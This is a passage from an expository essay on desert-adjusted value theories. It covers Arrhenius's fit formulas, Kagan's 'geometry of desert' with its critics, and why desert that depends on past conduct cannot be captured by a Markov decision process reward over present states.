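We can extend the result to larger groups by evening out two people's shares at a time. If four equally deserving people have 10, 8, 6 and 4 units, we can move them to 9, 9, 5 and 5, and then to 7 each. Each step is an improvement, so equal division is best. The proof shows that a theory can score each person separately and still require treating equals equally, which bears on Persson's complaint that fit theories leave out comparisons between people.

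### When there isn't enough for everyone

The proof covers only people who deserve the same amount. Each of Arrhenius's conditions compares different receipts at a single desert level, so the conditions don't determine how Ann and Ben should share six units when she deserves 8 and he deserves 2. The right split depends on the exact formula for F. The two formulas below satisfy his conditions, but they are illustrations, not his own proposals.

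The squared-gap formula is F = −c(p − d)², where c is a positive number that sets how much fit counts relative to welfare. The proportional formula divides this by the desert level, giving F = −c(p − d)²/d. The table gives the total value of four ways of sharing six units when c is 1.

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Squared-gap total | Proportional total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | −2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1 | −4 | 4.375 |
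| 4.8 | 1.2 | −4.88 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | −20 | 2.375 |

On the squared-gap formula, the best division gives Ann everything, which leaves each of them 2 units short. The penalty depends only on the size of the gap, so equal shortfalls minimise the total. If there were only four units, the best division would give Ann 5 and make Ben suffer 1 unit of pain to provide the fifth, again leaving them equally short. Like Carlson's formula, the squared-gap formula also gives no priority to someone who has 1 of the 2 units she deserves over someone who has 99 of 100. Arrhenius's conditions therefore allow the result that led him to reject Carlson's theory.

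Under the proportional formula, the best division gives Ann 4.8 and Ben 1.2, which is 60 per cent of what each deserves. The person who has 1 of the 2 units she deserves also comes first, because an extra unit improves her fit term by c/2, compared with c/100 for the person who has 99 of 100. Proportional division has a long history, and Hurka assumes a version of it for dividing a fixed quantity of pleasure or pain in *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (2014).

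However, the proportional formula fails when d is zero, negative or very small. If d is 0, it requires dividing by zero. If d is negative, the penalty becomes a reward that grows as a person's receipt moves further from what they deserve. Someone who deserves 0.01 units and gets 1 incurs a penalty of about 98c, which is absurdly large for such a small excess. According to Belardinelli's *Comparative and non-comparative aspects of desert-adjusted axiologies* (2020), Kagan rejects proportionality as an account of comparative justice because it can't handle zero and negative numbers.

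Belardinelli replies that we should measure welfare on a scale that is always positive. She finds that Feldman's and Arrhenius's theories both fail to satisfy proportionality, but that some other formulas that score each person separately do. Her positive scale avoids division by zero, but the proportional division then depends on where the scale starts. Suppose we add 10 to every welfare and desert level, so that Ann deserves 18 and Ben deserves 12, and they have 26 to share. Proportional shares are now 15.6 and 10.4, or 5.6 and 0.4 on the old scale. The more we add, the closer the shares on the old scale get to 6 and 0. Defenders of proportional division therefore need a reason for putting zero in one place rather than another.

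Skow describes the general problem as an "embarrassment of riches". General ideas about desert are easy to list, but too many formulas satisfy them. He picks one and defends it against the others. Kershnar and Tooley (2022), in *The Mathematics of Desert*, explain that his formula uses a logarithm and the ratio of welfare to desert. It is therefore undefined for some negative levels, and it gives a value of zero when someone who deserves nothing suffers terribly. They add that Skow never intended it for zero or negative levels.

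The choice of c raises a separate problem. It matters only when total welfare varies, but it often does. Suppose Ann has 8 units and Ben has 2, and Ben could have 4 more without anyone losing anything. On the squared-gap formula, this adds 4 to total welfare and reduces fit by 16c, so it is an improvement only if c is less than ¼. Arrhenius's conditions don't determine how large c should be.

Arrhenius intends p and d to cover a person's whole life, so a decision-maker using these formulas must know how much welfare Ann and Ben have already had, as well as their conduct. Suppose Ann deserves 8 units over her whole life and Ben deserves 2, and that Ann has already had 6 while Ben has had none. Each is now 2 units short, so the squared-gap formula divides the next 6 units equally.

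### Whether fit is a separate good

The additive theory avoids Hurka's objection that Feldman leaves no room for sorrow at a deserved punishment. The pain and the fit can have separate values, so we can regret the pain and welcome the fit. Likewise, if a person deserves 100 units of pleasure and gets 1, we can welcome the pleasure and regret the mismatch.

Besides replying that we can still be glad for the person, Arrhenius suggests that Feldman could deny that we should have any attitude to the pleasure by itself, because on Feldman's view it has no definite value until we know what the person deserves. Arrhenius doesn't think the additive formula depends on this dispute. When a person deserves and gets 1 unit, Feldman assigns a value of 2. The arithmetic is the same whether we say that the pleasure and the fit are worth 1 each, or that a single thing is worth 2 and the fit term is what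 remains after we subtract the welfare.

Welfare and fit could also be multiplied instead of added. Doubling welfare whenever the fit is perfect gives Feldman's figures for people who get exactly what they deserve. To give the same figures, the additive formula has to make perfect fit worth 1 for a person who deserves 1 and 100 for a person who deserves 100. But if we multiply, a person with no welfare contributes 0 however much they deserve, whereas Feldman's figure for someone who deserves 100 and gets nothing is −50. Arrhenius considers this an odd feature and prefers addition for its simplicity.

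Kershnar and Tooley object to counting fit as a good in its own right. If a person deserves 5 units of pain and suffers them, the additive formula gives −5 plus the value of perfect fit. If perfect fit is worth more than 5, the world is better for containing this person, which they find implausible. The squared-gap formula avoids this result because its fit term is never above zero. But it can imply that a deserving person with a good life makes the world worse. Someone who deserves 100 and gets 1 contributes 1 − 9,801c, which is negative if c is greater than 1/9,801. Kershnar and Tooley reject this implication too.

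Their own equations have a different weakness. One of them adds a person's desert level to their welfare and subtracts half the gap between the two. If two people deserve 10 each and share 10 units, every division scores 25, so the equation fails Carlson's second requirement in the same way as the simplest formula.

### Equality and priority

Arrhenius considered counting each extra unit of welfare for less the more a person already has, which would favour the worst off, but left this out in the hope that desert would make it unnecessary. Priority is the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Weber points out in *Should Desert Replace Equality?* that equality concerns only how much people have compared with one another, so two people can be fully equal whether both are doing well or both badly. Philosophers disagree about whether desert replaces priority and equality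 or competes with them.

Kagan, whose theory of desert is the most detailed, thinks that desert replaces equality and priority. Malcai and Segev (2024), in *The Imperialism of Desert*, discuss his main example. Suppose a sinner deserves 5 and has 15, while a saint deserves 50 and has 40. If we can benefit only one of them, equality and priority both favour the sinner, because he is worse off. All the fit formulas above favour the saint, and Kagan thinks it is obvious that we should benefit her. Feldman replies that someone who values equality as well as desert can agree, because desert can outweigh equality. But Kagan makes the stronger claim that there is no reason at all to prefer the sinner, not even one that desert outweighs.

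Malcai and Segev offer a more everyday example in support. Two people do the same job, one for 100 hours in a month and the other for 200. The one who worked less gets what he deserves, then asks for more because he is worse off than his colleague. His request seems misguided, and it's hard to find even a weak reason in its favour.

They also think Kagan should go further. He keeps total welfare as a separate value, but if giving the sinner more is no improvement in terms of equality, it is unclear why it is an improvement in terms of total welfare. This would also count against the additive formula, since its p term treats each extra unit as good no matter who gets it. Someone who accepts the argument would need a formula in which undeserved welfare adds nothing, which was supposed to be a defect of the simplest formula.

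On the other side, Malcai and Segev point out that desert doesn't apply to babies, yet it is good for babies to do well. It would be odd if welfare mattered for its own sake only until people became capable of deserving things. A defender of Kagan can answer that some goods are conditional. Many people think pleasure is good in itself except when it is sadistic, and welfare could similarly be good except when undeserved.

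Their other objection is a case they call the Desert Monster. Two decent people have 500 units each, which is exactly what each deserves. One of them then does a good deed and comes to deserve 510. No more goods are available, so we equalise the shortfalls by giving her 505 and the other person 495. She keeps doing good deeds, and each one makes her deserve a little more. By the time she deserves 1,500, equal shortfalls require giving her all 1,000 units and him none, though he has done nothing wrong. The squared-gap formula has the same implication, for the same reason that it left Ben with nothing. Proportional shares would leave the man with 250 at that point, but his share would keep shrinking as she did more, falling to 10 once she deserved 49,500.

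One response is to deny that good deeds can increase desert without limit, but Malcai and Segev find any cutoff arbitrary, and Kagan holds that more virtuous people always deserve more. The other response is to add priority to the theory, for example by replacing p with the square root of welfare, so that a person's first units count most. With the squared-gap fit term, Ben would then get about 0.2 of the six units if c is 1, and about 0.8 if c is 0.1. Richard Arneson combines desert with priority and total welfare, and Feldman's later theory combines desert with equality.

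Malcai and Segev suggest why the examples seem to support different conclusions, though they don't settle the dispute. When Kagan stipulates how much the sinner deserves, our sense of a reasonable figure may already reflect other concerns, such as the sinner's capacity to suffer. In the Desert Monster, the figures come only from people's deeds. The same question arises about Ben's 2 units. If that figure already reflects how badly off he would be with less, adding priority counts that concern twice. If it reflects only his year of cheating, we need some value other than desert to explain what is wrong with giving all six units to Ann.

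## Kagan's graphs of desert

The additive theory puts welfare and fit into one sum. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale University, leaves out the value of welfare itself and asks only how good or bad it is, as far as desert goes, for someone who deserves one amount of welfare to have another. His lecture *The Geometry of Desert* (Kagan 2005) works through this question with graphs. The lecture comes from a larger work, which he published as a book under the same title in 2012. Hurka counts 203 graphs in the book in his review, *The Geometry of Desert, by Shelly Kagan*.

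Kagan assumes without argument that it is good in itself for people to get what they deserve, and that more virtuous people deserve more welfare. He uses virtue as a placeholder for whatever the right desert base turns out to be, so for Ann and Ben we can replace it with a year of honest work or cheating.

### Fault forfeits first

An explosion in a factory has left two workers, Amos and Boris, in equal pain, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If nothing else distinguishes them, we should flip a coin. But if Boris caused the explosion by carelessly leaving a sparking mechanism on, most people would give the dose to Amos. Kagan calls the principle behind this judgment "fault forfeits first", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. People who are at fault have lower priority for help, but with two doses it would still be better to treat both men.

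Fault comes in degrees. If a third worker, Catherine, left the mechanism on deliberately to hurt Amos, a second dose should go to Boris before her. But if we can do far more for someone who is only slightly more at fault than another person, we should probably help the more culpable person first.

The simplest way to combine these ideas is to use multipliers like those that satisfied Feldman's principles, with lower numbers for people more at fault. Suppose Larry's multiplier is 0.8 and Tom's is 0.6, because Tom is more at fault. Giving Larry 10 units then counts for 8 and giving Tom 15 counts for 9, so it is better to help Tom.

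For people who deserve to suffer, this has the same defect as multiplying receipt by desert, which made harsher torture better without limit. Kagan's example is Dorian, who is vicious enough to have a multiplier of −0.3. Even people who believe Dorian deserves to suffer think that at some point he has suffered enough.

So the value of Dorian's suffering must rise to a maximum and then fall. Kagan draws this as a mountain. The horizontal axis shows a person's welfare, and the vertical axis shows how good or bad it is, from the standpoint of desert, that the person has it. The line peaks where the person has exactly the welfare they deserve and slopes down on both sides. Kagan thinks everyone's line has this shape, including the lines of people who deserve to be happy.

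If the sides of the mountain are straight, we can write it as a formula:

V(p, d) = h − s(d − p) if p < d;

V(p, d) = h − t(p − d) if p ≥ d.

Here h is the height of the peak, s is the value lost for each unit that a person falls short of their desert, and t is the value lost for each unit they have beyond it. A multiplier gives only one number per person, so it can't describe both sides of the peak. Kagan adds that a positive multiplier gives the slope on the left and a negative one gives the slope on the right, and nothing in the idea of a multiplier explains why the sign changes.

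### Where the peaks stand

More virtuous people have peaks further to the right. Those whom Kagan calls retributivists and moderates disagree about whether any peak can be to the left of zero, in the region of suffering. Retributivists think that a sufficiently vicious person deserves a life of suffering. Moderates think that nobody does, however vicious, so they reject negative peaks, but they can still accept fault forfeits first and the mountain shape. Both groups can accept that Ben deserves 2 units after his year of cheating, because his peak is still positive.

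Kagan thinks that moderates and many retributivists will put the peak of someone who is neither virtuous nor vicious somewhere to the right of zero. On this view, a person starts out deserving a fairly good life and can lose some or all of it through vice.

The downward slope on the right is harder to accept in the graphs of good people than in those of bad people. If a very virtuous person has more welfare than she deserves, this isn't obviously worse, even as far as desert goes, than her having exactly what she deserves. Kagan admits that his view may be cynical. He mentions the alternative that a sufficiently virtuous person's line levels off after the peak, but he doesn't explore it in the lecture.

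*Explaining the Geometry of Desert* goes further and draws a line that keeps rising past the deserved level, with each extra unit adding less than the one before, so that it approaches a ceiling. The slope changes abruptly at the deserved level, which marks that level as special. For people who deserve to suffer, the paper does draw a peak. The rising line conflicts with Kagan's view less than it seems to, because the paper's vertical axis includes the value of the welfare itself. Kagan can agree that giving a saint a little extra makes the world better overall, as long as the good of her extra welfare outweighs the loss in fit. The co-authors disagree with each other about whether the rise past the deserved level comes entirely from desert or partly from welfare itself.

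### Straight or curved sides

On a mountain with straight sides, each further unit of shortfall lowers the outcome's value by the same amount, which is why the simplest fit formula couldn't favour equal shares for equally deserving people. Sides that grow steeper further from the peak avoid this problem, in keeping with Arrhenius's second condition on fit. Kagan also finds curved sides more plausible, but he keeps drawing straight ones because they make the graphs easier to read and, he thinks, the difference doesn't affect his other points.

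The shape of the sides does affect how to divide a limited amount. Suppose Ann deserves 8 units and Ben deserves 2, but only 8 are available. For illustration, let each unit Ann lacks make the outcome worse by 2, and each unit Ben lacks make it worse by 1. With straight sides, Ann should get all 8 units, because a missing unit always matters less when it is Ben's. If the loss in value is instead proportional to the square of each person's shortfall, with the same weights of 2 and 1, the best division gives Ann about 7.33 units and Ben about 0.67. Curved sides therefore soften fault forfeits first, because the person with lower priority eventually becomes badly enough off that his further losses matter more than the other person's.

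### Steeper on one side

The losses in that example were greater for Ann because of an argument Kagan makes about a saint and a sinner. Suppose one of them can have exactly what they deserve, but the other must fall 10 units short. If their mountains have the same slopes, it makes no difference which person falls short. Kagan thinks it is clearly better for the sinner to fall short, so the left side of the saint's mountain must be steeper. If instead one of them must have 10 units too many, he thinks it is better for the saint to have them, so the right side of the saint's mountain must be gentler.

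As we go from vicious people to virtuous ones, the left side gets steadily steeper and the right side steadily gentler. Kagan calls this bell motion, because the mountains seem to swing like a bell. Hurka calls the swing clockwise because he goes from the virtuous to the vicious, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it counter-clockwise because it goes the other way. In the formula, s increases and t decreases as d increases.

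Hurka and the encyclopedia differ on which people have balanced mountains in Kagan's view. According to the encyclopedia, Kagan holds that if someone deserves a positive amount of welfare, it is better that they get too much than too little. Hurka reports that on Kagan's preferred view this is true of very virtuous people, but that if someone is only a little virtuous, too much is worse than too little. Ben deserves 2, so on the encyclopedia's account it is better that he gets 4 than 0, while on Hurka's it may well be worse. The argument from the saint and the sinner doesn't settle which account is right, because it shows only that the slopes change as virtue increases. Kagan says in the lecture that he has said little about how fast they change.

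Bell motion has an uncomfortable consequence for punishment. Suppose a vicious man deserves 10 units of suffering, and each unit beyond that reduces the value of the outcome by ½, while each unit he escapes reduces it by 2. The loss is then 2.5 if he suffers 15 units and 10 if he suffers 5. So from the standpoint of desert, punishing him 5 units too much is only a quarter as bad as punishing him 5 units too little. Hurka expects many people to say the opposite, that it is more unjust to overpunish someone, however bad he is, than to let him off lightly.

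Hurka also suggests a possible reply for Kagan, which is that the badness of the suffering itself is influencing our judgment. The figures partly support this. If we add the man's welfare to the score, suffering 15 units is 7.5 worse than suffering exactly 10, and suffering only 5 is 5 worse, so the lenient punishment comes out better overall. But Hurka thinks many people will maintain that excessive punishment is worse specifically as an injustice, and this reply doesn't answer them.

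For people who deserve good things, bell motion conflicts with an example from Arrhenius. Two people are each one unit short of what they deserve, one with 1 of 2 units and the other with 99 of 100. Arrhenius would give an extra unit to the first. Bell motion implies that it should go to the second, because a missing unit lowers the value of the outcome more when a more deserving person lacks it. Anyone who agrees with both Kagan about the saint and Arrhenius about the person with half of what she deserves has to explain how the cases differ. Perhaps we picture the sinner as someone who has done wrong, and the person who deserves 2 only as someone with a low level of desert. If so, our judgement about Kagan's example depends on fault, which a graph with a single scale of desert may not represent properly.

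### How high the peaks are

Kagan calls the line through all the peaks the skyline and considers three shapes for it. On the standard skyline, every peak has the same positive height, so it is equally good for anyone to get what they deserve. On the sea-level skyline, every peak has a height of zero, and getting what one deserves only removes something bad. On the V-shaped skyline, peaks are higher the further they are from zero desert in either direction, which is meant to express the idea that it matters more for very good and very bad people to get what they deserve. If a peak's height equals the size of the desert, a man who deserves and suffers 80 units of pain adds 80 to the value of the outcome, while someone who deserves and enjoys 20 units of pleasure adds only 20.

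Kagan leaves open whether more deserving people have higher peaks. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* favours higher peaks, claiming that it seems more valuable for a saint to get the 30 units he deserves than for someone less impressive to get the 10 they deserve. The encyclopedia points out that if judging "from the standpoint of desert" means considering only the fit between what people receive and what they deserve, the two cases are equally good and there is nothing to debate. The saint's case is still better overall because it contains more welfare. Since Kagan doesn't find the answer obvious, he must mean something else by the phrase, though it's unclear what.

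For many purposes the height makes no difference. If we are dividing welfare among a fixed group of people whose deserts are also fixed, each person's h is the same whatever they receive, so it cancels out when we compare divisions and only the sides of the mountains matter. Hurka argues for unequal heights by suggesting that if we could give either Nelson Mandela or a slightly virtuous person the happiness he deserves, it would be better to give it to Mandela. Suppose they deserve 100 and 10 units, both have nothing, and each missing unit makes the outcome worse by 1. Then bringing Mandela to his peak adds 100 and bringing the other man to his adds 10, even if the peaks are equally high. So we can agree with Hurka about Mandela without accepting unequal heights.

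This may also be part of what is wrong with the V shape. Tadros (2017), in *Moving Mountains*, argues that the V-shaped skyline does not represent the idea Kagan wants it to represent. How much it matters that a person gets what they deserve rather than something else seems to depend on how far the line falls away from the peak, and the line can fall gently even from a high peak.

The heights of the peaks do matter when a choice affects who exists or how virtuous they are. On the standard skyline, adding a villain who suffers exactly as much as he deserves makes the world better as far as desert goes. Results like this led Kershnar and Tooley to reject fit as a good in its own right. On the sea-level skyline, adding him makes the world neither better nor worse in that respect. Arrhenius's fit term can take either form, and its squared-gap version has its peaks at sea level.

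Tadros's other objection concerns changes in virtue. He thinks Kagan's account implies that we have reason to change people's virtue to fit their welfare, as well as their welfare to fit their virtue. Suppose a saint deserves 50 units of welfare but is stuck at 10, which is 40 below her peak. Suppose also that all peaks are equally high and that each missing unit makes the world worse by 1. If we corrupted her until she deserved only 10, she would be at her peak, and the world would be 40 better from the standpoint of desert. Tadros finds it implausible that we have such reasons.

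A defender could say that virtue is good in itself, and that its loss counts against corrupting her from some other standpoint. This blocks the conclusion that we should corrupt her, but Tadros can reply that there wasn't even one good reason to do it. Higher peaks for the virtuous would remove the reason altogether if they rise by at least 1 for each extra unit deserved, since the saint's peak would then be at least 40 higher before her corruption than after it. This argument supports unequal heights better than the example of Mandela does, but only for people who deserve positive amounts.

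### Keeping people in proportion

So far this section has covered only noncomparative desert, which concerns whether each person, considered alone, has what they deserve. Adding up several people's scores is still noncomparative, because nobody's score depends on anybody else. Kagan thinks a complete theory also needs comparative desert, which concerns whether how people fare relative to one another matches what they deserve.

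Kagan's example is Alfred and Bertha. Bertha is much more virtuous and has exactly what she deserves. Alfred has more than either of them deserves, and we can't take any of it away. Noncomparative desert counts against giving Bertha more, since she would then have too much as well. But Kagan thinks there is some reason to raise her above Alfred, because she deserves to be better off than he is. He thinks most people feel this, even if noncomparative desert turns out to outweigh that reason.

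On the traditional account of comparative desert, which Kagan calls the ratio view, people's welfare should be in the same ratio as their virtue, or as what they deserve. Hurka traces this view to Aristotle and finds similar views in Kant and Ross. If Bertha deserves twice as much as Alfred, she should have twice as much, whether that means 6 units to his 3 or 300 to his 150.

Kagan gives several cases against the ratio view. In one that Hurka reports from the book, A is twice as virtuous as B, and B is suffering 10 units of pain that nobody can relieve. To keep the ratio, A would have to suffer 20 units. In another, A has no virtue, deserves nothing and has a welfare of 0, while B deserves 10. A's desert is zero times B's, and A's welfare is zero times B's whatever B's welfare is, so the ratio view ranks giving B 10 units, a million units or a life of pain equally.

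In the remaining case, A deserves to suffer. He deserves −10 and B deserves 20, so on the ratio view B should have two units of pleasure for each unit of A's pain. If A is at −5, which is better than he deserves, B should then be at 10, half of what she deserves. Kagan considers it absurd that a virtuous person should have less than she deserves because a vicious person got off lightly.

### Standing equally far below the peak

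Kagan proposes instead that people should be treated equally badly, or equally well, by the standards of noncomparative desert. The vertical distance between a person's peak and where they actually are, which Kagan calls the Y gap, measures how far their situation falls short of the ideal. On his view, a distribution satisfies comparative desert perfectly only if everyone's Y gap is the same size and everyone is on the same side of their peak, so that if one person has too much, so does everyone else. The second condition is needed because a gap of a given size usually corresponds to two points, one on each side of the peak.

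This gives sensible answers in the cases that defeat the ratio view. When A deserves nothing and has nothing, he is at his peak, so B should be at hers, with the 10 she deserves. When A deserves −10 and is at −5, he has too much, so B should have more than the 20 she deserves. If the right sides of their mountains are equally steep, she should have 25. Bell motion raises this figure because it makes her right side gentler than his. If each extra unit moves him down by 2 and her by ½, he is 10 below his peak, and she needs 20 extra units, for a total of 40, to be 10 below hers.

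The twice-as-virtuous person doesn't have to suffer either. Suppose A deserves 20 and B deserves 10, and B is stuck at −10, which is 20 units short. If the left sides are equally steep, A should also be 20 units short and have 0. If A's left side is twice as steep, so that each unit she is missing matters twice as much, she should be only 10 short and have 10. Some people will still deny that there is any reason to take welfare from A because B is in pain, but this is an objection to all comparative desert, including the ratio view.

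Because the proposal relies on gaps, it needs lines that fall on both sides of the peak. If a very virtuous person's line levels off to the right of the peak, as some moderates might prefer, no amount of extra welfare gives her the same gap as a sinner who has more than he deserves, and perfect comparative desert is impossible. The proposal also defines only when comparative desert is perfectly satisfied. To choose between two imperfect distributions, we need to know how bad unequal gaps are. Kagan's lecture doesn't cover this, or how to weigh comparative against noncomparative desert when they conflict. According to Hurka, Kagan's book does discuss how to measure comparative value when gaps are unequal.

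### Hurka's defence of proportion

Hurka calls the equal-gap view original and "certainly a serious contender", but thinks its results can favour the virtuous too much. Suppose B is five times as virtuous as A and his peak is five times as high. A deserves 10 units of happiness and B deserves 50, and both peaks have straight, equally steep sides. If A is stuck with 5 units, half of what she deserves, then on the equal-gap view B must also be 5 units short. That puts him at 45, which is 90 per cent of what he deserves and nine times what A has. People who think in terms of proportion would expect him to have 25.

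B's gap depends only on how steeply the line falls, not on the height of his peak, so he would also get 45 if the peaks were equally high. Bell motion makes the result more extreme. If each missing unit lowers the outcome's value twice as much for B as for A, B should be only 2.5 units short, at 47.5. So someone who finds 45 too much for B has to object to the slopes or to equal gaps, because changing the skyline wouldn't change his share.

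Hurka also thinks that a proportional view can survive Kagan's cases if we formulate it more carefully than its classical defenders did. On this version, when A is twice as virtuous as B, there is a best division of happiness and a worst division of pain, and the worst is for A to suffer twice as much as B. A defender can therefore condemn the result that Kagan attributes to the ratio view. When one person is virtuous and the other vicious, the defender can say that no single division is best, and that we should proportion happiness among the virtuous and pain among the vicious, but not one to the other. Hurka asks whether anyone really thinks Mandela's happiness should be in proportion to the suffering of the dictator Idi Amin.

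This means giving up what Kagan calls optimism, the assumption that whatever one person has, some level for the other completely satisfies comparative desert. Hurka doubts that optimism is compelling, and it does seem optional, since noncomparative desert can still determine what a saint and a villain should each have when comparative desert doesn't settle the matter. But his repairs don't obviously help with the person who deserves nothing and has nothing. They can rule out a life of pain for B, the more virtuous person, who shouldn't bear all the pain, but proportion still provides no reason to prefer 10 units for B to a million. A defender would have to say that a million is too much only by the noncomparative standard, which is reasonable if one accepts that standard.

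On a proportional view, the comparative and noncomparative standards always agree about the best way to divide a fixed amount. The proportional fit formula given earlier shows why. Its penalty is (p − d)²/d, so the value of a little more welfare depends only on the percentage of their deserved welfare that a person already has. If two people each have 80 per cent of what they deserve, a little more welfare adds the same value for either, and moving welfare between them gains nothing. For this to hold in general, according to Hurka, the mountains must have curved sides and the same shape, and must be larger for more virtuous people. He ties higher peaks to a related condition, though the formula here divides welfare proportionally with all its peaks at zero.

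On Kagan's view, the two standards can conflict. Suppose that in the earlier example of 8 units for Ann and Ben, the graphs have straight sides, and the outcome loses 2 in value for each unit Ann lacks and 1 for each unit Ben lacks.

| Division | Ann gets | Ben gets | Ann's gap | Ben's gap | Total of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best noncomparatively | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal gaps | 7.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
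| In proportion | 6.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

Curved sides would bring the best noncomparative division and the equal-gap division closer together, but the two would still differ. With squared shortfalls and the same weights, the best noncomparative division gives Ann about 7.33 units and the equal-gap division gives her about 7.17. Whether agreement is a virtue is debatable. If comparative and noncomparative desert are different values, we might expect them to conflict sometimes, as they do for Alfred and Bertha. Hurka compares them with egalitarian views, where equality and priority agree whenever the total is fixed.

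He has two further complaints. The first is that Kagan defines comparative desert in terms of gaps on the noncomparative graph, so nobody can value comparative desert alone, as Aristotle seems to have done, and what comparative desert requires changes whenever we revise the slopes. The second is that the equal-gap view implies that there is something good about two equally virtuous people suffering equal pain. A defender could reply that equal gaps only remove something bad, just as getting what one deserves does on the sea-level skyline. The first complaint is harder to answer, since disputes about bell motion become disputes about how much Ben should have when Ann is stuck with a certain amount.

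### What the graphs can settle

Kagan's graphs may not help to answer the moral questions they depict. In the lecture he leaves open which skyline is right, how fast the slopes change, how virtue translates into a deserved level of welfare, and how to weigh comparative against noncomparative desert. If someone so skilled with the graphs doesn't get these answers from them, the graphs probably can't provide them.

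The graphs may even mislead. The claim that a good person can be too happy needs its own argument. It doesn't follow from the more easily accepted claim that a villain can suffer more than he deserves, though drawing both as peaks can make it seem to. A peak also represents desert as an exact amount, while ordinary judgments might support only a rough range. And because the peak reflects a net total, people who have acted very differently can have the same peak.

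Token punishment is a harder case. Suppose a war criminal deserves 100 units of suffering and a court imposes 1. On Kagan's graph this is slightly better than letting him go free, since he is closer to his peak. Many people would think it worse, because a trivial sentence mocks justice and lets him feel he has answered for his crimes. Kagan could say that the insult to the victims is bad for reasons other than desert. If a critic insists that the insult is bad as a matter of desert, we could draw a line that dips at small amounts of suffering before it climbs to the peak. Kagan's method allows this, but we would draw the dip because we had already decided that token punishment is worse than none.

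In the lecture, Kagan grants that he could have presented the theory without graphs, but says they make it easy to compare rival theories and to see a person's whole profile at once. That seems right and useful. When all the mountains in a graph have the same slopes, it is easy to see that the theory treats equal shortfalls as equally bad for a saint and a sinner. The squared-gap formula has the same implication, but it is easier to miss in the algebra. Hurka adds that finishing a graph requires deciding where a line goes, which raises questions one might never have asked otherwise.

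If we find these detailed questions about desert engaging and feel pulled in both directions, Kagan also thinks this is indirect evidence that desert is valuable. This is weak evidence. People have argued in great detail over which insults to their honour call for a duel, and we can follow such arguments and even have opinions about them without believing that duels are ever called for. The examples used to answer the questions also work only if we already think desert matters, since someone who didn't would have no view about whether the saint or the sinner should fall short.

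### Other people's pasts

*Explaining the Geometry of Desert* rejects comparative desert entirely. Suppose two saints, Sebastian and Thomas, each deserve 20 units but have 8 and 4. If comparative desert matters, Sebastian's dropping to 4 is an improvement in one respect, although it helps nobody. To test this, the paper puts the saints on separate, otherwise uninhabited islands, where Sebastian loses part of his hand to an infection and falls to 4. It then removes Thomas from the story. If matching Thomas had been even slightly good, Sebastian's loss should now be worse, since nothing offsets it. The paper concludes that it is no worse.

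Kagan's theory does imply that there is an improvement, since equally deserving people have equal gaps only if they have equal welfare. He can say that noncomparative desert counts against the injury and outweighs the improvement, as it would on any reasonable trade-off. The islands example is meant to show that there is no improvement to outweigh. But the islands also remove everything that usually makes us compare people, such as their living together or depending on the same distributor. Someone could accept comparative desert among colleagues who share a bonus but deny it among castaways who have never met.

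Hurka defends comparative desert with the example of a state that executes every Black murderer who deserves to die but only some of the white murderers who do. The injustice seems to go beyond some white murderers escaping what they deserve. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* replies that racism explains our reaction. If juries unknowingly executed a higher share of good-looking murderers, because people judge good-looking people more harshly for bad acts, the pattern would seem a much weaker reason to abolish the penalty. That is plausible, but it shows that the pattern matters less without racism, and a defender of comparative desert needs only for it to matter a little.

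The dispute affects what a decision-maker has to know. On a noncomparative theory, Ann's contribution to the value of an outcome depends only on her own desert level and what she receives. Ben's past affects which division is best, because he is competing for the same units, but it doesn't change how good or bad Ann's share is. If comparative desert matters too, the value of Ann's share also depends on Ben's past. Suppose Ann deserves 8 and has 6, Ben has nothing, and the left sides of their mountains are equally steep. If Ben cheated and deserves 2, both are 2 units short, and comparative desert is satisfied. If Ben worked as hard as Ann and deserves 8, he is 8 short to her 2, and the fact that she has done so much better than he has counts in favour of lowering her share.

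With a thousand workers, the value of Ann's six units would depend on the conduct of the other 999, including those whose shares nobody can change any more. Kagan's principle requires equal gaps for all the relevant individuals, so we also have to decide who is relevant, for example whether a colleague who left the firm in March still counts.

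## Putting earlier conduct into the state of a decision problem

Someone who divides welfare by desert needs to know what the relevant individuals did, whoever they turn out to be. In the case of Ann and Ben, the present state doesn't contain this information.

### What a utility of the present cannot do

Suppose the decision-maker has a utility function u, which assigns a number to each division of the ten units in the present state, and prefers divisions with higher numbers. Let u(8, 2) be the utility of giving Ann 8 units and Ben 2. If Ann did the work, we need

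u(8, 2) > u(2, 8).

If Ben did the work, we need

u(2, 8) > u(8, 2).

The present state and the available divisions are the same in both versions of the past, so u assigns the same values in both. No function satisfies both inequalities, so no utility function that depends only on the present ranks the divisions correctly in both versions.

The proof needs only the premise that 8 for the worker and 2 for the cheat is better than the reverse. Feldman's multipliers, the fit formulas and Kagan's graphs all imply that, so it doesn't matter here which of them is right.

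We can use the simplest fit formula to see how much such a utility loses.

| | Ann 8, Ben 2 | 5 each | Ann 2, Ben 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann worked | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Ben worked | −2 | 4 | 10 |

A utility function that depends only on the present can rank equal shares first, which scores 4 when 10 was available. If the two pasts are equally likely, no fixed division has an expected score above 4, so knowing who worked raises the best expected score from 4 to 10.

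If the pasts are not equally likely, the best fixed division can favour the person who cheated. Suppose Ann and Ben repeat the job every year, and Ann is the one who works in nine years out of ten. On the squared-gap formula, the best fixed division gives her 7.4 units every year, including the year she cheats.

Feldman's theory needs no changes, because it assigns values to whole possible worlds, and each cell in the table is the value of a different world. The difficulty arises only if utility must depend on a single moment, as the standard methods for planning over time require.

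### Decision problems with no past

Most of those methods assume that the problem is a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a), which is a number for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, usually just below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

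A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The process is Markov because the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the process reached that state.

This assumption makes planning manageable. The value of a state under the best policy satisfies an equation due to the mathematician Richard Bellman:

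V(s) = the maximum over actions a of R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. A planner can therefore work with one number for each state and action, however the process reached that state. But if the reward depends on who worked, the number for giving Ann 8 units has to be both 10 and −2.

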